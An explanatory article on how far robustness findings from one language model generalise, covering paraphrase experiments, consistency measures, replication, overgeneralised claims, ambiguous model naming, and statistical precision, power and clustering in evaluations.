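# How far findings from one language model can be trusted: sample size, generalisation and replication in robustness research

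## What is a robustness finding, and what does it mean to replicate one?

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt. Researchers test what a model can do by assembling a dataset of questions, called items, and marking the model's answers. A run is one pass of the model over the items. Two runs can give different answers to the same item because a model normally picks its words partly at random.

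Robustness is how little a language model's answers or accuracy change when the input changes in a way that does not affect the correct answer. Such a change is called a perturbation, and might be a paraphrase of the question or a rude remark placed before it. Studies that put new numbers into a mathematics problem stretch this definition slightly, because the correct answer changes and only the method of solution stays the same.

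Many papers present findings of this kind as facts about language models in general, although the evidence comes from one model and a modest number of items. Whether that generalisation is justified depends on what the experiment sampled and on what other researchers found when they repeated it.

### One small experiment

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measures how much models' accuracy falls when questions are reworded. The researchers took questions from ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice school science questions with an easy part and a harder one, and had a language model paraphrase each question. As an invented example, "Which gas do plants take from the air to make food?" might become "To make their food, plants absorb which gas from the air?" The researchers then tested models on both versions and marked the answers against the same key. Mistral-7B-Instruct,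 a small open model, answered 84% of the easy questions correctly in their original wording and ten percentage points fewer after paraphrasing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, answered 90% correctly in the original wording. The robustness finding is the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing, which was between six and ten points across both models and both parts of ARC.

A change in score on paraphrased questions counts as a robustness finding only if the paraphrases kept the meaning. A careless paraphrase can change the question, so that the model loses marks for a reason unrelated to robustness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded every paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks for equivalence. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending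 on the dataset. That is good, but the remaining 2% to 8% is not negligible when the effect is only a few points.

### Two measures of robustness

The simpler measure is the drop in average accuracy, which is accuracy on the original wording minus accuracy on the altered wording. The other common measure is the share of items that the model answers the same way under every variant, whether or not the answer is correct. The two measures can differ widely, as an example with ten invented multiple-choice questions shows.

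| Question | Correct answer | Answer to original | Answer to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | D | D |
| 5 | A | A | C |
| 6 | B | B | D |
| 7 | C | A | C |
| 8 | D | B | D |
| 9 | A | C | C |
| 10 | B | D | A |

The model gets six out of ten questions right both before and after paraphrasing, so the drop in accuracy is zero, but it gives the same answer to only five of them. Its answers to questions 5 and 6 went from right to wrong and its answers to 7 and 8 from wrong to right, so these changes cancel in the average. On question 9 it gives the same wrong answer both times. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that weak models could likewise be highly consistent but inaccurate. Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together, with a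 correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match).

This cancelling is common in real data. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four datasets, and accuracy typically moved by five points or less. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on the original wording of TruthfulQA, a dataset about popular misconceptions, and the same when the researchers took its most frequent result across the paraphrases of each question. However, the two results differed for 23% of the questions. Some of these differences may be between a wrong answer and no answer, because the researchers counted "not attempted" as a separate result. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy but changed the answer on 8% to 23% of items.

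The consistency measure gets harder to satisfy with every variant a researcher adds. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models each item in 24 forms. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell independently from one form to the next, it would be right on all 24 forms for only about 48% of items (0.97²⁴). The real models did far better. On a task of judging whether film reviews were favourable, their accuracy was 95% to 97% and their consistency 81% to 94%. A consistency of 85% is therefore respectable over 24 forms but would be poor over two, and readers cannot compare the figure across studies without knowing how many variants each one used.

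Accuracy gives a rough idea of consistency. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data, it accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency across models and datasets. But it can be a poor guide to a particular model's consistency. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but their consistency was 78% and 56%.

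### What the experiment samples

Every robustness experiment samples items, wordings, runs and models, even if the researchers don't think of them all as samples. Each sample supports generalising only to others of its kind, so testing a large number of items, for example, doesn't show that the result holds for other models.

Sampling more questions supports the claim that an effect extends to similar ones. The US standards institute NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions but not on the population.

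When a robustness finding is about wording, the claim is that rewording in general has the effect, not just one unlucky phrase. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on a single variant. It tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants, and ran each model six times on each prompt. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. A researcher who had written only one of the four would have reported either a severe weakness or almost none, depending on which one it was.

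Repeated runs show whether a changed answer comes from the changed wording or would have changed anyway. Faghih and colleagues removed the chance element by using deterministic decoding, a setting under which the model does not draw its words at random. This isolates the wording, at the price of not showing how the model behaves under the random settings that people commonly use. Kelly and colleagues kept the providers' default settings and measured the chance element. Their five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right in four runs on each of the four variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. (Some variants in this test change the correct answer as well as the wording,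 and the team kept only prompts that had defeated some model, so the figures describe hard cases.)

Of everything a study samples, the models are what researchers most often forget to treat as a sample. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Under that theory, a researcher must decide whether the models in a study are a fixed set or a random sample. If they are a fixed set, the conclusions apply only to those models. If they represent a larger population, the uncertainty of the result should include the differences among models, which a study of one model cannot estimate. It is harder to decide how many models are enough, since many of them resemble one another.

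### Confidence intervals and p-values

One of the two standard ways to express sampling uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which is a range around an estimate. The method for computing it captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies carried out in the same way. Kelly and colleagues give the single-try accuracy of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as 95.6%, plus or minus 1.7 points, an interval of 93.9% to 97.3%. The interval accounts for the chance that other questions of the same kind would have suited the model better or worse, but not for differences between models, however many questions are used.

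A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the perturbation had no effect. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports that adding an instruction to reason step by step to a set of arithmetic questions raised accuracy by 2.78 points, with a p-value of 0.18. If the instruction did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 18 studies out of 100. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the effect is absent, and a high p-value does not show that there is no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real one.

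### How strong is the claim?

If a paraphrase lowers a model's accuracy and the statistics are sound, the weakest claim the researcher can make is that the effect exists in this model. Testing enough items, wordings and runs can establish that, and it may be all that a company using the model needs to know. But even this claim may be too broad. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, recommends that researchers often limit a causal claim to the exact wording they tested, unless they have shown that it holds for other wordings.

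A stronger claim is that the effect exists in most current models. Testing it requires a sample that represents those models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models differ in their training data, architecture and further training, so a result from one model, or one family of related models, may not carry over to others. The paraphrase experiment on ARC led to the conclusion that brittleness is a shared vulnerability, but it covered only two models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Finding the effect in both shows that it is not peculiar to one model, but provides little evidence about models many times larger. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine models from six families, but all nine were open models, which anyone can download, and they advise caution in extending the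 result to closed commercial models.

The strongest claim is that the effect is a property of language models in general. This includes models that nobody has built yet, so testing any number of existing models isn't enough to establish it. The claim also needs an explanation that ties the effect to something all language models share, such as learning to predict text, and that explanation has to pass tests of its own. Nosek and Errington (2020) argue in *What is replication?* that any one experiment covers a small part of the conditions under which a claim might hold, and theory has to cover the rest.

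### Reproduction and replication

Researchers can check a published finding in several ways, each of which tests something different. To reproduce it, they rerun the original code on the original data and see whether they get the same number. For a robustness study, that means marking the stored answers again, which catches errors in the analysis but involves no new answers. A direct replication collects new data with the original model, items and procedure, where these are still available. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with other models, items or wordings. Vaugrante and colleagues ran a conceptual replication of five published prompting techniques, using six models and 750 hand-picked questions.

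Researchers define these terms differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as reusing the original data and code and replicability as collecting new data, which matches the usage above. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, swap the two words and apply "robustness" to findings that hold up across different models. Sources also disagree about whether testing a new population, which is comparable to testing a new model, is direct or conceptual replication. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) counts a change of population as conceptual replication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes an influential scheme by the psychologist Stefan Schmidt that treats it as a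 variant of direct replication. The encyclopedia adds that in practice the two kinds lie on a continuum.

Direct replication tests less with language models than it does in psychology. A psychologist who repeats an experiment recruits new participants, and so learns whether the first group was unusual. A researcher who gives the same model the same items gets only new runs, so the replication can't show whether the original items were unrepresentative. Because runs differ, a replication also shouldn't have to produce identical answers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that it succeeds when repeated runs produce the same distribution of results.

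The original model is often no longer available to test. A commercial model name can cover several fixed, dated versions, called snapshots, and the company decides how long each stays available. Before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash were already going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave the older model out. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) observes that, because of such changes and incomplete records of the original studies, attempts to repeat work on commercial models meet the standard definitions of neither reproducibility nor replicability.

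A failed conceptual replication is hard to interpret because so much differs from the original study. The first result may have been a fluke, or the effect may be real but occur only under conditions that the second study did not meet. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's experiment showing that a chemical released by a nerve slows a frog's heart. Attempts to repeat it failed until physiologists realised that Loewi had used winter frogs and the others summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. An effect in a language model could easily depend on the model's snapshot in the same way.

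Nosek and Errington conclude that the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is at best irrelevant. They count a study as a replication only if a success would raise confidence in the original claim and a failure would lower it. Many conceptual replications do not qualify, because researchers count a success as support but attribute a failure to the new conditions. Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, also rejects conceptual replication, and defines a replication as an experiment that resamples the components the original treated as random. By this definition, testing a robustness finding on a new model is a replication if the original claim was about language models in general, and a failure then counts against that claim. If the claim was about one named model, the test is a separate study.

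## How do results from one model come to be stated as facts about all of them?

A paper often claims different things in different places. The results section reports a measurement on one named model, while the title and abstract may describe language models in general. Whether a test on a new model can count against the finding depends on what the paper claimed. The table below shows how the claim changes from the results to the title in an invented study of rewording.

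| Part of the paper | Wording |
|---|---|
| Results | The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 answered 81% of 300 science questions correctly, and 75% after rewording. |
| Discussion | Rewording a question lowers GPT-4o's accuracy. |
| Abstract | Rewording a question lowers the accuracy of large language models. |
| Title | Large Language Models Are Brittle |

The discussion leaves out the snapshot and the kind of question, the abstract also leaves out the model's name, and the title also leaves out the perturbation. Each omission seems small and makes the sentence easier to read, but the 300 questions support only the claim in the first row. The claims in the later rows would need evidence from other snapshots, questions, models and perturbations, which the study did not collect.

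Researchers can also describe the task too broadly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss GSM8K, a popular dataset of school arithmetic problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when results on "math problems" are interpreted as evidence of "logical reasoning". Suppose a researcher changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, sees one model's score fall and concludes that language models cannot reason. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which covers only one model and school arithmetic.

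### Cost, access and one dominant company

Researchers often don't examine their choice of model, according to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Commercial models run on the company's own servers and are easy to use, and many companies offer free or cheap versions. Running an open model locally can take a lot of computing power and expertise. Testing more models also adds work. An experiment with 500 questions, ten wordings of each and five runs needs 25,000 answers per model.

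Cost also affects which open models researchers pick. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Among mentions of open models of known size, 44% were of models with seven or eight billion parameters. Models of this size, including the two in the paraphrase experiment on ARC, are cheap to run.

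Of the papers from 2023 onwards, 47.8% used a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of those papers used one of OpenAI's. Dong and colleagues conclude that much of what the field knows about language models is about one company's product. A quirk of that product, such as its safety filtering, can look like a general property of language models because thousands of studies used the same product.

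That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the 95% includes papers that also tested other models and papers that used an OpenAI model only as a tool, for instance to label data. More than half of the papers from the same period (53.6%) used at least one open model.

Reliance on a single model family is also declining. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers from across the sciences that used language models. The share using only one family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in the first half of 2026. Among single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% to 44.2%. However, a paper that uses two families may not have repeated its main experiment on both. Researchers also still cite many findings from 2023 and 2024, when GPT models were the usual choice.

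### Incentives to claim more

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, suggests three reasons why researchers overstate claims that a new model or method is the best available. These may also explain why a researcher who tested one model writes about all of them. First, under pressure to publish, authors who make bold claims have an advantage over those who hedge. Second, readers tend to read a general claim into even a factual phrase such as "ranks first on this benchmark". Third, conferences and journals do not penalise authors whose claims exceed their evidence. These explanations are plausible, but Oh did not test them, for example by comparing how reviewers treat bold and cautious versions of the same paper.

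What Oh did measure is how often the evidence falls short of the claim. The study took ten public leaderboards, which rank models by their average score over many tasks, and compared the top models in pairs. It checked whether the higher-ranked model in each pair met three conditions:

- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of that lead across tasks.
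- It kept its lead after the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the pairs, the higher-ranked model failed at least one condition. The rate was lower on the two leaderboards for text-based language models, at 39% and 44%, and reached 75% on one for time-series forecasting. A model that fails a condition still ranks higher because its average is higher, but "state of the art" suggests a broader superiority than the scores show. Oh's diagnosis, that a small study is harmless until it is described in overly broad terms, applies to rankings as well as to robustness.

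Researchers who use commercial models have a further incentive to generalise, because a finding about one snapshot loses practical interest when the company withdraws it. Among the papers in Dong and colleagues' sample that used a major commercial model, 34.3% had relied on at least one version that no longer ran by June 2026. A claim about language models in general seems to stay relevant after the model it was based on is withdrawn, even though nobody can repeat the experiment. Repeating the work is difficult even while models remain available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* found only five studies fit to reproduce, and could not fully reproduce any of them.

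### A review of 72 security papers

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, counted how often researchers draw conclusions about models they did not test. They searched eight leading conferences in computer security and software engineering for 2023 and 2024, and reviewed all 72 papers in which a language model was essential to security-related work. Some studied the safety of the models themselves, and others used models for tasks such as finding flaws in code.

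Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers, with two assigned to each. They looked for nine pitfalls, including test data that had leaked into a model's training data and inputs too long for the model to read in full. The two reviewers first judged the paper without seeing each other's assessments, then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 decisions, out of 648, on which the pairs still disagreed. Every paper had at least one pitfall that affected some or all of its results. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

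One of the nine is the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers generalise from the models they tested to others, or to a whole class of models, without enough evidence. The reviewers marked it as present in 14 papers (19.4%), partly present in 19 (26.4%) and likely present in one, for a total of 34 (47.2%). Five of the 34 discussed the problem.

The 47.2% figure includes some mild cases. Reviewers marked the fallacy as present only when a paper made an explicit claim about untested models. They used "partly present" for very vague claims, such as a statement that "LLMs" cannot decipher code disguised by a particular tool. On a cautious reading, a fifth of the papers clearly overgeneralised and another quarter did so partly or vaguely.

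The reviewers also agreed less on this pitfall than on any of the other eight. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably partly because some readers take "LLMs" to mean every model, while others take it as shorthand for the models in the study. The review covers a single field in two early years, so its percentages may not hold for robustness research today.

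### One name, several models

The most common pitfall in the review was model ambiguity, which means failing to identify a model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one. It was present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine (12.5%), and none of them discussed it. The standard was strict, because a single missing detail was enough, such as an open model's quantization level (how coarsely its parameters have been rounded to save memory). But reviewers agreed much better on this pitfall, at 0.69, and Dong and colleagues found the same habit in a far larger sample, where only 14.0% of 56,359 mentions of commercial models included an exact snapshot.

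Evertz and colleagues tested whether the missing detail matters by rebuilding a published method for detecting hate speech on Twitter. The original paper named its model only as GPT-4. The method gives a model a tweet, a list of newly emerging insults and targets, and a series of questions that lead it to a decision. Evertz and colleagues ran the method on three OpenAI models that they treated as snapshots of GPT-4, using tweets about Covid vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and the invasion of Ukraine.

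| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

Recall is the share of tweets labelled hateful that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged tweets that were labelled hateful. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. If so, gpt-4-0613 caught 128 hateful tweets and gpt-4-0125-preview caught 64. A platform that adopted the method based on the published results could miss 28 or 92 of the 156 hateful tweets, depending on which version of GPT-4 it used.

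The models apparently differed in how they defined hate. One tweet crudely insulted someone for being unvaccinated. The oldest model classified it as hate aimed at a group, while gpt-4.1 classified it as merely toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. The two later models flagged fewer tweets overall, so they missed more hateful ones but raised fewer false alarms. Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could probably correct this. They offer the experiment as an illustration of the problem rather than an estimate of its usual size.

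It is also debatable whether these are three versions of one model. OpenAI sells GPT-4.1 under its own name, and Evertz and colleagues themselves list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in their paper. The experiment therefore shows how much models that a researcher might reasonably call "GPT-4" can differ, not that a product changed while its name stayed the same. More specific names can also be ambiguous. Michaelov and colleagues count three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default version may change with each release.

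In robustness research, a result about "GPT-4" can be a generalisation even if it makes no claim about other language models, because the name covers several snapshots. Suppose one team finds that rewording tweets sharply lowers GPT-4's recall, and a second team finds no such drop. If neither reports which snapshot it used, nobody can tell whether the second team failed to replicate the effect or tested a different model.

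### Missing statistics

A paper may name the exact model snapshot it tested and still lack support for its narrowest claim, that the result holds for that model on similar questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), with 29 experts assessing the articles. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other 84% cannot tell from the reported comparisons whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance would produce.

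The choice of questions raises a similar concern. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks selected their items purely at random from a defined range of possible items, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Researchers can also reasonably choose items deliberately to cover a subject, but an easily available dataset may differ from the wider set of questions it is meant to represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use convenient numbers, so a model's score would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers.

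A single expert assessed most of the articles in the review, and agreement was only moderate (0.52, again corrected for chance) on the 46 that two experts read. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It covers how benchmarks are built, not robustness experiments, but robustness researchers often reword questions from these same datasets.

### Is a limitations section enough?

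Researchers can reply that general wording is shorthand, and that they state its limits later in the paper. Many do state them, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did with their caution about closed models. Specialists also know that a result from one model may not transfer to others, and an abstract that named every snapshot would be tedious to read.

Some general statements need evidence from only one model. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a single system is enough for an existence proof, which shows that something is possible. If one model loses ten points when questions are reworded, then language models *can* be sensitive to wording, and the claim that all of them are robust is false. Existence proofs are particularly useful in research on harm, where one widely used product that behaves badly is reason enough to act. But readers easily take "LLMs can be sensitive to wording" to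 mean that they usually are, which results from one model cannot establish.

Only five of the 34 papers that Evertz and colleagues flagged for the surrogate fallacy discussed the limits of generalising from the models they tested. This shows that authors who overgeneralise seldom correct the impression elsewhere in the paper. It is not a fair measure of the whole field, because a paper that confined its claims to the models it tested would not have been flagged.

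People who read only a paper's abstract may miss qualifications made later in the text. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals asserted their main result, on a scale from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, including one on electronics, the discussion section had a lower average rating than the abstract or the conclusions. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. The evidence is indirect, since all eight journals belong to one publisher, no person checked the ratings, and a strongly worded claim is not necessarily a broad one. It suggests that reading only the abstract, or an AI summary based on it, will often make a finding seem more certain than the full article warrants.

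A limitations section is therefore not enough when the abstract makes a general claim. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether the claims in their abstract and introduction reflect how far the results should generalise. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces this checklist. However, authors answer the question about their own work. Stating the model and the number of questions in the abstract would add about ten words and require no new experiments.

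A finding is also hard to refute when the abstract states it about language models in general but the limitations section restricts it to the models tested. If another team tests a different model and finds no effect, its result contradicts the abstract but is consistent with the limitations section.

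## How much can a score on 50, 100 or 1,000 questions tell us?

A score on one set of questions is an estimate of a model's accuracy on similar questions. Its precision depends on the number of questions, whether they share a source, and how many times the model answers each one. When a study compares two conditions, the precision of the measured difference also depends on whether both conditions use the same questions.

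### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model would answer a proportion p of all questions of some kind correctly, and a researcher draws n of them at random. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong answer lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores makes the variance n times smaller. The standard error is the square root of the result, and gives the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

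standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In a large sample, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

If a model scores 82% on 50 questions, the standard error is 5.4 points and the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points, from 71% to 93%. The interval narrows to ±7.5 points with 100 questions and ±2.4 with 1,000. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

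### Comparing the same questions before and after

Robustness studies compare two scores, normally from asking a model the same questions in two wordings. If the sample happens to contain easy questions, both scores rise, so the sampling error largely cancels out in the difference. If the scores came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is larger than either one.

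A paired comparison uses this by measuring the change on each question. In the invented example below, the model does worse on 7% of questions after rewording and better on 3%.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| Wrong before | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of 100 answers, seven change from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by four points. The variance of the change per question is 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04², or 0.0984. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give 0.3192, more than three times as much. The 95% interval around the four-point drop is ±6 points if the researcher pairs the results by question and ±11 if not.

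The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which leaves out the 90 questions whose results did not change. If rewording has no effect, each result that changed is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the test calculates how often ten coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare prompts on the same 164 programming problems. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying documents, describes an unpaired test on such data as invalid and less powerful.

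Under the exact version of McNemar's test, a study cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level if fewer than six results change between right and wrong, because even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625. With 50 questions and a tenth of the results changing, a researcher should expect only five changes.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 15 of 20 flawed test cases with one prompt and 18 with another. The second prompt gained four cases and lost one. The 95% interval for this 15-point rise runs from −7 to +37 points, with a p-value of 0.38, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

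### How many questions does a comparison need?

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the changes / effect²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the example above, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.0984 / 0.04², or about 480 questions. Without the pairing, the study would need about 1,570 questions in each condition.

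With only 100 questions, the same study would have about a 25% chance of detecting the four-point drop, and studies that did detect it would tend to overestimate its size.

The number of questions needed also depends on how many answers change in each direction. If 12% of answers went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, the net drop would still be four points, but the study would need about 970 questions because changes in both directions add noise. Researchers therefore need to estimate how many answers will change, using a pilot or an earlier study.

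Small samples were a problem in language research long before current models. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest improvement that various test sets could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the improvements papers had claimed. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.62 points, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63. On WNLI, with 147 items, the figures were 5.26 and 1.72. Larger test sets generally had more power. They estimated that only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

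The team also examined 117 comparisons in which people rated the output of language systems, drawn from 41 papers at a leading 2019 conference, and 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer. The power estimates for test sets are approximate, because most papers did not publish answers question by question and the team had to predict how often two systems would agree. Even so, better predictions seem unlikely to show that a test set is large enough if its smallest detectable improvement is more than twice the improvement usually claimed.

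Recent prompt studies have the same limit, even when they report many evaluations. The programming study tested five models on 164 problems under 27 combinations of instructions, for a total of 22,140 evaluations, but a comparison of two prompts on one model still uses only 164 problems. If the outcome changed on a tenth of them, the comparison would have 80% power only for effects of about seven percentage points or more.

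*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each concept it tested. It detected 52 biases, which averaged 3.4 points. Even with that many pairs, the 95% intervals for 17 of the biases included zero.

When a small study finds little effect, readers can mistake the lack of evidence for evidence of robustness. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how far prompt wording affects models that grade text. On three of its four tasks, 36 of 68 individual results were smaller than the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, so the paper bases its main claims on pooled data. Pooling is sensible, but the count of 36 needs some caution because it depends on the observed effects, which are noisy. Card and colleagues advise against judging a study's power from its own result.

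Carefully chosen questions can estimate a model's accuracy better than the same number of random ones. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 selected questions to estimate models' accuracy on all of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with an average error under two points. For a model with 82% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about three points. The method selects questions on which success or failure predicts the results on many others, and the paper warns that it can fail when those patterns are spurious, as they may be for a specialised model. Perturbing the questions might also disrupt the patterns, so a robustness researcher would have to check that the selection still worked on the altered questions.

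### Questions that share a template

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Many robustness datasets violate this assumption, because researchers create variants by changing the numbers in a template or write several paraphrases of each question. A model that solves one variant will usually solve the next, so the second variant adds less information than an unrelated question would.

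Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same template. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. For example, 5,000 questions built from 100 templates have 50 questions per template. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the 5,000 questions carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. For a model that scores 82%, the 95% interval is then ±5.4 points, compared with ±1.1 from the simple formula.

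Writing more variants of each template would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template, 100 templates can't estimate the score more precisely than 100/0.5, or 200, independent questions, however many variants each template has. Exceeding that limit requires new templates.

The correlation can be even higher in practice. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured it at about 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a dataset of school arithmetic problems built from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals do not account for this difference, and in the ten-template sets they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

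This correlation comes from one model, and Qiu warns that it is specific to the pairing of model and dataset. Among 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was mostly between 0.007 and 0.073. Tasks from one repository evidently have much less in common than variants of one arithmetic problem.

Researchers can correct for clustering by computing a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions from the same source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three datasets. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which presents the same arithmetic problems in many languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which has the same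 effect on precision as discarding about seven in ten questions. On RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large.

The correction needs a reasonable number of templates. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. A study with very few templates has to use a correlation estimated from earlier data.

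A paired comparison is affected by correlation between the changes in score, rather than between the scores themselves. A template that a model fails in every version contributes no change. But if new numbers make the model fail on one template and don't affect it on another, the changes will cluster, and Miller gives a version of the formula for that case. A study with ten paraphrases of each of 50 questions likewise has 500 comparisons but only 50 clusters.

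### More questions or more runs?

A model can score 82% in two different ways. It might always answer the same 82% of the questions correctly, or it might have an 82% chance on every question and succeed on a different set each time. A single run has the same standard error in both cases. In the first, all the uncertainty is item noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and running the model again on the same questions would produce the same score. In the second, it is all run noise, which comes from chance in the model's answers and averages out over repeated runs.

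Real models fall somewhere in between. If a researcher averages K runs of each of n questions, the variance of the score is

(item variance + run variance / K) / n

More questions shrink both parts. More runs shrink only the run variance, and the item variance stays however many times the model answers.

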